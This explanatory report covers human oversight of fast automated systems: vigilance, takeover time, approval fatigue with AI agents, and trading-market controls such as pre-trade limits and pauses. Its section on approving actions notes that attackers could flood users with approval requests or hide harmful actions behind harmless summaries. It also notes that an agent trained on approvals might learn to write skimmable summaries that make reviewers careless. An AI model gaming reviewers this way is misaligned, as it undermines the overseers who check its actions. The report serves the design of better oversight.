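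Movement at the edge of vision guides attention, so a page of text that scrolls at the same speed whether or not anything is wrong gives little guidance. The layout of an overseer's screen matters too. In the 2018 experiment, the slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. The students also caught somewhat more crossings in the easiest layout, 53% compared with 48%.

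### Long watches and reliable machines

The students in these experiments saw about one crossing a second for a minute or so at a time, but an overseer may wait hours for a fault. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps and to report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and researchers have since found it in people who look for computer intrusions, operate partly automated trains and supervise industrial plants.

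The problem is worse when faults are rare. A person who has seen nothing wrong for hours has good reason to think the next odd reading is harmless too, and so may adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a fault. Hits and false alarms then both fall, and a manager who looks only at false alarms could mistake the change for improvement.

Reliable automation can also lead people to stop checking, which psychologists call automation complacency. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported experiments in which people used a simple computer flight simulator for several half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the engine instruments for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the software missed one. The software caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people and alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes for others.

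After about 20 minutes of monitoring instruments alongside other tasks, people whose software had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose software varied in reliability. Other people, who had only the instruments to monitor, caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so tiredness alone can't explain the result. People with several tasks seem to have moved their attention to the ones that needed it and left the instruments to software that behaved predictably.

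That is reasonable behavior for someone with three jobs, and users of AI agents are usually in the same position. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that a user has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's steps, judging whether those steps are safe and foreseeing their consequences. The lesson from the flight simulator is that a company that wants someone to catch an agent's failures should give that person no other work. Making the agent less reliable on purpose would also keep people alert, but it would cause more failures.

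Mitchell and her co-authors also cite what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. A developer who has let an agent write all the code for months may be alert but still unable to recognize a bad change.

Oversight can still be boring when nobody has to keep up with a live system. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting.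 They still doubted that their feedback had any effect, which is unsurprising because the lecturer had decided to use it only once to update the assistant. The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it shows what can reduce an overseer's motivation but not how much oversight suffers.

### The time to take over

An overseer who notices a fault still needs time to act on it. Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control from automation after being asked to. The best measurements come from automated driving, where takeover time is longer than a simple reaction time because the driver may have to look up, work out what is happening, put their hands on the wheel and choose between steering and braking.

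*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Take-over time averaged about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road.

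These figures are averages, and a safe design must also allow for slow drivers. They also measure only how soon drivers act, and a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer badly. Gaube and colleagues argue that, in oversight generally, a person can take over safely only if they are sufficiently aware of the situation.

The car in the first section was half a second from a barrier, so it would have crashed more than two seconds before an average driver took over, which takes 2.7 seconds. At 30 meters a second, a car travels 81 meters in that time. If the driver then brakes hard, slowing by 7 meters a second every second, the car needs another 64 meters to stop. It would therefore have to recognize the problem and alert the driver about 145 meters before the barrier.

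People who supervise software have even less time to intervene. Within 2.7 seconds, a malfunctioning trading program has already made trades, and an agent deleting a database may have finished. Nobody has shown that takeover times from driving apply to people who supervise software. They probably take longer, because they have no steering wheel to grab and may have to read a good deal before they know what to stop.

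Some faults do leave time to take over. If a car drifts sideways at 0.2 meters a second and has a meter to spare, the driver has five seconds. A person can step in soon enough only if the time between the first visible sign and the harm is longer than the time they need to notice the sign, understand it and act. The speed of the agent's individual actions matters only to the extent that it shortens the time between the sign and the harm.

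### One person and many machines

The same kind of sum as Senders's gives a limit on how many machines one person can supervise. The robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the term "fan-out" for this number in 2003. Suppose a robot can work acceptably for *NT* seconds without attention, its neglect time, and then needs *IT* seconds of a person's time, its interaction time. Each robot takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the person's time, so the largest number one person can serve is

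*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = 1 + *NT*/*IT*.

If a delivery robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten robots. If a coding agent works for 20 seconds after each answer before asking another question, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out (the number of agents one person can manage) is about 1.7, which is enough for one agent but not two.

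The formula assumes that the machines are alike, that they need help one at a time, and that switching between them takes no time. None of these assumptions is quite true. If ten robots need a minute of help each, some will often need it at the same time, and all but one of those will stand idle while they wait, like Senders's dials. A person who returns to a robot also has to remember or find out what it was doing. Adding that time to *IT* lowers the fan-out. If the person with ten delivery robots needs another minute to catch up with each one, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5.

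The hardest assumption to justify for a fast agent is that it can go without attention for a known time. If one person had tried to supervise all thousand agents in the Fermat run with 30-second checks, each agent would have had to work safely alone for more than eight hours between checks, and would have received only three or four checks in the whole 28.7 hours. That schedule might be good enough for answering the agents' questions, but it would not protect against an agent that could do serious damage in a few seconds. Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, which is often far more than the number they can guard.

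### Approving every action

One way around the time limit is to make the agent wait. Many coding agents stop before a risky command and ask the user to approve it, so the user can take as long as they like. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a version of this at Amazon Web Services, where the user can confirm an action or take back control to change its details.

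When an AI system waits for approval before each action, people have time to judge the action, but they may have many requests to review. People who have approved a long series of harmless actions tend to approve the next one without reading it. Developers call this approval fatigue. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, both Anthropic and Perplexity call it a core weakness of asking for approval of each action. Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attackers to exploit it, either by flooding the user with requests or by hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

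*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, ten of them harmful. If the user has to approve only the 20 that look riskiest, which include eight of the harmful ones, the user reads carefully and catches 90% of those eight, or about seven. If the user has to approve all 500, they are clicking through by the end of the day and catch only 40% of the harmful actions, or four. Asking about every action would work better only if the user caught more than 72% of the harmful ones across all 500 requests.

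The numbers in this example are invented, and a developer would have to measure how a user's hit rate falls as the requests increase. The argument also depends on how well software picks out the risky actions. If the first gate had flagged only four of the ten risky actions, it would have done worse than asking about every action.

Much of the evidence about agents is still indirect. Mitchell and her co-authors rely partly on self-reports, interviews with developers and studies of other kinds of automation. They cite experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These assumptions save time and will often be right, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

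Several proposals would change the software. An agent could have a fixed list of actions it may take alone, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgment. It could finish a sensible unit of work and show all its changes together, so that the user can see how they relate. Other software could check whatever doesn't need judgment. For an important decision, the user could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen.

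Employers would have to make changes as well. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also suggest that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. Reviewers need enough time, and a company that rewards them for the number of actions they approve encourages them to rush.

A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many they catch. It needs to plant a fairly large number to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the measured hit rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Planting errors also makes faults more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. A simpler warning sign is a reviewer who spends less and less time on each request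 while approving the same share. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing better.

Careless approvals can also affect the agent. If a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the agent to get more of them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even more careless. Mitchell and her co-authors present this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it in a deployed system. If the loop occurs, it would be a reason to check approvals against independent evidence before training on them.

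Faas and colleagues, following a classification by Baum and Laux, distinguish a person who is part of the process from one who stands outside it and can correct it. Someone who must approve every output is part of the process. If they approve as a matter of routine, they provide no oversight, even though the records show a human decision for every action.

### What live monitoring can still do

Live monitoring works better when people watch conditions that change slowly. If a reading takes ten minutes to rise and fall, by Senders's rule it needs one look every five minutes. Even if each look takes five seconds, checking 20 such readings would take only a third of an overseer's time, and the overseer would have minutes rather than milliseconds to respond.

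Many measures of a fast agent's behavior can change slowly enough for a person to follow. An overseer can't follow each order that a trading program sends, but can see that its losses have grown all morning or that it has been canceling a larger share of its orders. The supervisor of a thousand software agents can watch their total spending, the number that are stuck and the share of their commands that fail. The monitoring software has to average the fast data before displaying them. If it shows only one value every few minutes, a slow trend can appear that doesn't exist, like the trading program's imaginary drift in the first section.

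People can also watch the conditions in which an agent operates. Heavy rain, a dirty camera or an unusual news event may put a fast agent in a situation it wasn't designed for. An overseer who sees rain coming can tell a fleet of automated cars to slow down or stay parked without judging any steering movement. This works because the overseer acts before the fast behavior starts to go wrong.

Averages conceal brief failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million actions, its hourly failure rate will look normal until somebody discovers the damage. Live monitoring should therefore be combined with slower kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe a real-time layer, where a radiologist might fix an error in an AI-written report about a patient, and at least two others. In systemic oversight, developers and managers look for patterns across many cases and change the system,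 for example by retraining it when its accuracy drifts. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, so a hospital's compliance officer could order retraining after reading patients' reports.

The framework leaves open how much work to give each layer, and most of its support comes from theory and experience with older kinds of automation. For fast agents, people's limited attention and the time they need to take over suggest moving most judgments of individual actions out of the real-time layer. A person watching live can still monitor trends and conditions, and decide whether the agent should be running. Other people can examine individual actions later from records, while preset limits handle faults that would do harm before anyone could respond.

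People can miss changes in a slow reading when busier ones share the screen. In the 2018 dial experiment, students caught only 31% of the crossings on the slowest dial, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. Scores varied widely among the dials, so the slow movement may not fully explain the result. But the students looked at that dial more often than Senders's rule required and still missed most of its crossings. An overseer who has to catch a slow drift would probably do better with a separate display and a reminder to check it every few minutes.

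## Alarms, limits and pauses in algorithmic trading

Firms and exchanges supervise trading programs with preset limits, alarms and pauses. Some of the price movements they must handle last only a fraction of a second.

### Crashes shorter than 1.5 seconds

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a crash whenever a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%. A spike was the same movement upward. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, an average of at least a dozen per trading day. One crash took 25 milliseconds. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as events lasting 900 to 1,000.

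Among events longer than a second, sizes followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Slower price movements follow the same pattern. It did not hold for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. The researchers concluded that people still influence prices over a second or more, and that below these thresholds machines trade only with one another. They note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate. Crashes may have the lower threshold because most traders own shares and react to a fall as quickly as they can.

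The match with chess is weak evidence, because reaction times vary by task and the price data didn't show who was trading. Johnson and colleagues, who published a later version of the work in 2013, acknowledge that other explanations may fit and that testing them may require data on who made each trade.

Their own explanation is crowding. They modeled a market of *N* traders who each have two strategies for reacting to the last *m* price movements. The model contains 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders share a strategy and buy or sell together. The typical size of price movements is then between about

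*N*/√(3 · 2^(*m*+1))

and √2 times that amount. If strategies greatly outnumber traders, it is only about √*N*. With 1,000 traders who look at three past movements, there are 16 strategies, and the typical movement is 144 to 204 units. With far more strategies than traders, it is about 32. Fast programs have little time to consider the past, so the researchers place them in the crowded case. The model shows that crowding could cause frequent crashes without any news, but it doesn't show that real trading programs are crowded in this way.

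In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) offer an explanation for very fast, extreme price moves that applies whether people or machines are trading. In their account, traders cancel their offers and leave gaps in the order book, and the price jumps across a gap when someone places an order to trade at once at the best available price. They examined 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and another 100, mostly the same, in 2021, and compared the results with earlier findings for 2007 and 2008. The largest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, which fits this account. The spread, the difference between the best prices for buying and selling, also widened before the events began. Most events came just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when the order book is filling up or emptying.

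Other possible causes include the division of trading among many exchanges, and a type of order that lets a trader take the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. People can cause the events too. In 2007 and 2008, 60% of the events began when a single order moved the price sharply. Henrichs and his co-authors don't rule out any of these mechanisms, and they lacked the complete order-book records needed to see the gaps open. Crowding and gaps could also work together, if many similar programs cancel their offers at the same moment.

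Using the same 1.5-second definition as Johnson and colleagues, they counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase isn't clear evidence of a trend, because American Airlines alone had 444 events on one day in January 2021, during a short squeeze in which traders who had bet that the price would fall had to buy shares back.

If gaps are the main cause, an overseer's software could treat a widening spread as a warning. But the researchers looked at spreads around crashes and spikes, so their results don't show how often spreads widen without a crash or spike following, and an alarm based on spreads might be wrong nearly every time. Even if the alarm were right, the event would be over by the time a person looked. Most prices stayed near the new level at first, and whether they recovered was usually settled within 50 to 100 trades. A trader who arrives a few seconds late can still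 decide whether the new price makes sense.

### From preset limits to next-day surveillance

European law divides the supervision of trading programs into steps that run at different speeds. The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in finance as RTS 6. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the part on controls as *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017).

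| Step | What the software does | When | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Blocks orders with extreme prices or sizes, caps the number of messages, and disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions | Before an order reaches the exchange | Where to set the limits, when to allow an exception, and whether to switch a disabled strategy back on |
| Real-time alerts | Flags unexpected or disorderly trading | Within five seconds of the event | Whether something is wrong, and whether to adjust the program or withdraw from the market |
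| Stop function | Cancels any or all orders that have not yet traded | Immediately, once someone uses it | Whether to stop, and which orders to cancel |
| Post-trade controls | Compares the firm's holdings and risks with its limits | Continuously | Whether to reduce the risk or shut the program down |
| Surveillance for manipulation | Searches all orders and trades for suspicious patterns | By the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if people do part of the work | Whether a pattern has an innocent explanation, and whether to report it |

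The five-second rule limits how long the software can take to raise an alert, while people have to respond "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. The introduction to the EU regulation calls for alerts as close to instant as technology allows. Even an instant alert would come too late for a person to stop a 25-millisecond crash, so real-time alerts mainly help with faults that continue.

People make the most important decision, where to set the limits, before trading begins. A program might be able to send 100 orders a second, each worth up to $50,000. If an alert takes five seconds to appear and a person needs ten more to stop the program, it could send $75 million of orders before it stops. A firm that can't accept that risk would gain much more from a lower limit on each order, fewer orders a second, or a cap on total holdings that automatically blocks further orders than from hiring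 a more attentive overseer.

RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring by the trader in charge of the program and by risk staff who don't report to that trader. The risk staff need enough knowledge to follow up alerts and enough authority to challenge the trader. These requirements match the preconditions for intervention that Gaube and colleagues identify, but they don't guarantee that anyone will understand a particular alert.

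Stopping a program halfway can leave a firm exposed, for example if the program has bought shares but hasn't yet sold the futures that would offset the risk. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how to handle outstanding orders and positions, and to ensure they can shut a program down without disrupting the market. They must also be able to trace each order to a program and a trader, desk or client, so that they can cancel the faulty orders and leave the rest.

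Surveillance for manipulation can be slower because it involves judging intent. A trader might place large orders to mislead other traders, with no intention of trading, and then cancel them. Cancellations are normal, though, so someone has to compare the pattern with the firm's other activity. Firms must check at least once a year whether their surveillance software produces too many false alarms or misses too much. They must also be able to replay orders and trades in fine detail.

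### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail. One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

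The update reused an old setting that switched on this abandoned code. The code had once counted shares and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. It produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

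The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the order program and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. Someone who did read one might still have been puzzled, because Power Peg was the abandoned code, which the company hadn't used for nine years.

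Once trading began, senior employees saw large holdings building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to customer orders. But the account combined holdings from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen showed holdings but not the limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, perhaps because the most recent change seemed the likely cause. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The staff could have disconnected the program without finding the cause, but Knight had no procedures to guide them in such an incident.

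Simple automatic limits could have stopped the losses much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. If those positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second. Software could also have compared the orders entering the program with the orders leaving it and alerted staff to a mismatch. At Knight's average rate, an alert after five seconds would have come about 7,400 trades in. If someone had then stopped the program, the company would have avoided almost all of the other 4 million trades.

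Knight had an earlier warning as well. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other programs could send mistaken orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

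Knight had no proper alarm, but a London trader at Citigroup had more warnings than fit on the screen. On May 2, 2022, the trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created a $444 billion order spread over 349 stocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down.

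The window mixed hard blocks, which stop an order and can't be overridden by the trader, with soft blocks, which stop an order only until the trader chooses to continue. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 of the 711 messages were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without having to read them. The trader then clicked "OK" on another window, which showed that the remaining basket was worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

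Automatic controls stopped most of the order:

| What happened to the $444 billion | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it in the order-entry system | $248 billion |
| The trading system blocked it before trading began | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended it while the basket was trading | $163 billion |
| It was sold | $1.4 billion |
| The trader canceled it before it was sold | $25 billion |

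The last figure is what remains after subtracting the others. Citigroup's program also divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which gave the trader some time to notice the mistake. The trader canceled the order at 9:10 a.m., 14 minutes after entering it. By then an index of European shares had fallen more than 4% from the previous day's close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

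Two other teams were supposed to catch errors like this one. One had nobody on duty because of planned leave and had handed its work to another desk eight minutes before the trader entered the order. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order, and sent a reminder four hours later.

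A single limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the entire order, while more alerts would not have helped. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since 2013. The London desk instead had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock, which Citigroup later lowered to $250 million.

Citigroup had also seen the effects of poorly sorted alerts before. In May 2018, a client wanted the company to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Citigroup's monitoring software didn't rank alerts by value or urgency, or show that the two orders belonged together. Employees dealt with the purchase first and found the rejected sale only after the closing auction. The resulting one-sided purchase cost $2.7 million.

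### New guidance and AI-driven trading

After the 2022 crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such limits, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust. The briefing, which isn't binding, advises that traders should not be able to get around a hard block, even by getting a colleague's consent or splitting up the order. It also advises that several soft blocks in a row should alert the monitoring staff.

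ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. That might not have helped at Citigroup, because a trader who has confused two fields could easily confuse them again. Requiring the trader to type the basket's total value would be a better test. ESMA wants firms whose programs divide orders to add up the small orders and compare the total with the original, a check that Knight lacked.

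Some firms now use reinforcement learning, deep learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional programs turn into orders, often with no person in between. Pre-trade limits still work because they check the order itself, however the firm arrived at it. Knowing when a program has changed is harder. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Retraining can also change what counts as normal trading, so an alarm that compares a program with its past behavior may need resetting each time.

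The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, so the Act's human oversight requirement doesn't apply to it, but firms must still follow the trading rules. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions and to cover this in their annual self-assessments. Its briefing gives no figures on how often AI-driven programs cause disorderly trading or whether existing alarms detect it.

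### Pausing the whole market

A firm can't stop a fall in prices caused by many firms at once just by stopping its own programs. One such fall was the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9% within 36 minutes (Turiel and Aste, 2022, *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*). Prices were already falling that afternoon when an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

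High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, reached their risk limits and began to sell. They also traded the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The selling program used volume to indicate how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster as volume rose. That indicator was slow, and it was misleading during the sell-off. Meanwhile, many other firms' programs hit their safety limits and stopped trading, which left even fewer buyers.

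At 2:45:28 p.m., computers at the CME futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. The CME's software calculated that a chain of these sales would carry the price outside an allowed range, which triggered the pause under a preset rule.

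During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The pause lasted five seconds, about twice the average takeover time in automated driving, so a few alert traders may have had time to act, but nobody could have investigated the cause. The pause probably helped mainly by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another. This is hard to confirm from a single case, because buyers might have returned anyway.

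The pause covered only the futures. Over the following minutes, some individual shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were ones nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from what the shares had been worth moments before.

In response, US exchanges adopted the limit-up limit-down rule and began phasing it in during 2013. It combines a limit that takes effect instantly with a pause long enough for people to act. For most large companies' shares, the limits for most of the day are 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100, the shares can't trade below $95 or above $105.

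If the lowest price at which anyone will sell falls to $95, a 15-second period begins in which trading can continue within the limits. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues as normal. Otherwise, the exchange where the company is listed declares a five-minute pause that applies on every US exchange. Traders can use those minutes to look for news, cancel mistaken orders and decide what price they would accept. The stock then reopens with an auction that combines their orders.

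The rule does little about most of the events that Johnson and colleagues counted. A 0.8% fall stays well inside a 5% limit and ends long before 15 seconds have passed. But if a stock fell by 10% in 25 milliseconds, the limit would prevent the second half of the fall without anyone having to react.

### Objections to pauses

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price toward the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 1994 Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed with a mathematical model that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, making prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

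In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if a major index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four trading days. The second time, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening, and the trading day lasted about half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, but the rule gave them an incentive to hurry, since anyone who waited could be unable to sell until the next day.

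Defenders of pauses reply that this incentive depends on how the pause is designed. Traders lose little by waiting five seconds or even five minutes, so they have less reason to rush than when the market may close for the day. Wider gaps between thresholds should also help. A separate US rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again at 13%. Trading halted at the first threshold on four days in March 2020, and the index never reached the second. This shows that one halt need not lead straight to another, though it doesn't prove that the halts calmed anyone.

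Another argument for pauses is that prices during a crash are a poor guide to what a stock is worth. Someone who wants to buy at a low price may hold back because they can't tell what price they will get, or whether other traders know something they don't. A pause gives such buyers time to place orders. It helps much less when real bad news is driving the price down, since the stock will still be worth less after the pause.

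Pauses in some securities can also make it harder to price others. On August 24, 2015, the limit-up limit-down rule triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the funds held shares, and traders normally kept a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever was cheaper. That became difficult when the fund or some of its holdings weren't trading. A five-minute pause might have been useful to someone overseeing a single stock, but someone overseeing hundreds had too many pauses to examine.

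When individual firms stop trading on their own, they may spread a crash from one stock to another. Turiel and Aste examined sudden price jumps in 300 Nasdaq stocks, minute by minute, from January 2017 to September 2020. Jumps involving only a few stocks mostly affected thinly traded ones. When more than about five stocks jumped together, they often included heavily traded companies such as Apple and Microsoft. Turiel and Aste suggest that a trading firm with one risk limit for all its business may withdraw from many stocks at once when it reaches that limit. They had no records of firms' decisions, so they couldn't observe these withdrawals. If the suggestion is right, a stop that protects one firm can make the market more fragile, and a pause that applies to everyone avoids part of that problem.

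A milder alternative to halting the market is to slow it down. In 2016, a US exchange began delaying orders by 350 microseconds, using a 38-mile coil of optical fiber, to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders (Johnson, 2017, *To slow, or not to slow?*). The delay is far too short to help a person judge anything, and Johnson argues that nobody knew how it would affect the market as a whole.

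Delays can also mislead trading programs. Johnson describes half a second of trading in one company's shares when reports of earlier trades arrived late, in three bunches. Each bunch came a few milliseconds before a sudden change in the price. He suggests that programs mistook the bunches for a burst of new activity and reacted. The example shows only that the bunches and the price changes happened close together, and the delays were accidental.

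## Recording fast behavior and re-running it

Johnson could tell that the trade reports were late because his data recorded both when each trade took place on an exchange and when the market-wide feed reported it. Reviewers with only the reporting times would have mistaken each late bunch for a real burst of trading. The trade times alone would have hidden the bunches, so the programs would have seemed to react to nothing. People who review a fast agent afterwards depend on details like these because they can't watch the events again.

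### What a record must contain

A record has to capture the agent's actions often enough to show their pattern, since sampling too slowly can produce patterns that never existed. It also has to include what the agent was responding to. If an automated car brakes hard on an empty road and the record contains only its speed and braking, a reviewer can't tell whether the camera software misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian or the control software braked when no obstacle had been detected. Engineers would have to repair a different part of the car in each case.

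Settings and software versions count as inputs too. At Knight Capital, one server ran outdated code, so the same customer order could produce completely different behavior depending on which server received it. For an agent built on a language model, the inputs are its instructions, every document and tool result it received, and the exact version of the model.

When several machines are involved, reviewers also need to know what happened first. Each machine stamps events with the time on its own clock, and clocks drift apart. Suppose a price falls and a trading program reacts 2 milliseconds later by sending an order to sell. One server logs prices and another logs orders, and the order server's clock is 5 milliseconds slow:

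| Event | True time | Clock error | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price falls | 10:00:00.010 | None | 10:00:00.010 |
| The program sends its sell order | 10:00:00.012 | 5 ms slow | 10:00:00.007 |

If a program sells 2 milliseconds after a price falls, but the order server's clock is 5 milliseconds slow, the log will show the sale 3 milliseconds before the fall. A reviewer would probably conclude that the sale caused the fall, or that somebody knew about it in advance. If the clock were 5 milliseconds fast, the log would show the two events in the right order, but the program would seem to take 7 milliseconds to react.

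Suppose different clocks time events A and B, each clock is within *ε* of the correct time, and the log shows B occurring *g* after A. One clock may be fast and the other slow, so the true gap lies between *g* − 2*ε* and *g* + 2*ε*. The reviewer can be sure that A came first only if *g* is greater than 2*ε*.

Reviewers can sometimes work out the order of events without accurate clocks, because a reply can't come before the message it answers. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to record this order. Each machine adds one to a counter at every event and includes its count in every message it sends. The receiving machine then moves its own counter past that number. If one event could have influenced another, it always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove influence because unrelated events are numbered too. The method suits software agents that work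 by sending one another messages. Rival trading firms don't share counters, so their regulators rely on clocks to put events in order.

Distance provides another check on a log. Light takes almost 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New Jersey, so if a log shows a program in New Jersey responding to a Chicago trade after 1 millisecond, either a clock is wrong or the program was responding to something else.

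### Clock rules for trading

The European Commission (2025) replaced RTS 25, the EU's rule on trading clocks, with Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, whose clock requirements took effect on March 2, 2026. Like the old rule (reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation), the new one requires high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, the international standard. It also requires time stamps in steps of 0.1 microseconds or less, while the old rule allowed steps of 1 microsecond.

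US rules apply to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order for a listed stock or option from its creation until it trades or someone cancels it. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, two years after the Flash Crash. The limits appear in CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020), and the last column of this table follows from doubling them:

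| Clock | Largest allowed error | Two such clocks can differ by |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-frequency traders, and EU exchanges that process an order within 1 ms | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| Slower EU exchanges | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| US brokers | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| EU voice trading; US manual orders | 1 second | 2 seconds |

The 5-millisecond disagreement between clocks in the example would break the rule for two high-frequency traders in Europe, but two US brokers' clocks could differ by 100 milliseconds without breaking any rule. Johnson's late trade reports arrived only a few milliseconds before the price changes, so reviewers could tell which came first with clocks accurate to 100 microseconds, but not with the two brokers' clocks.

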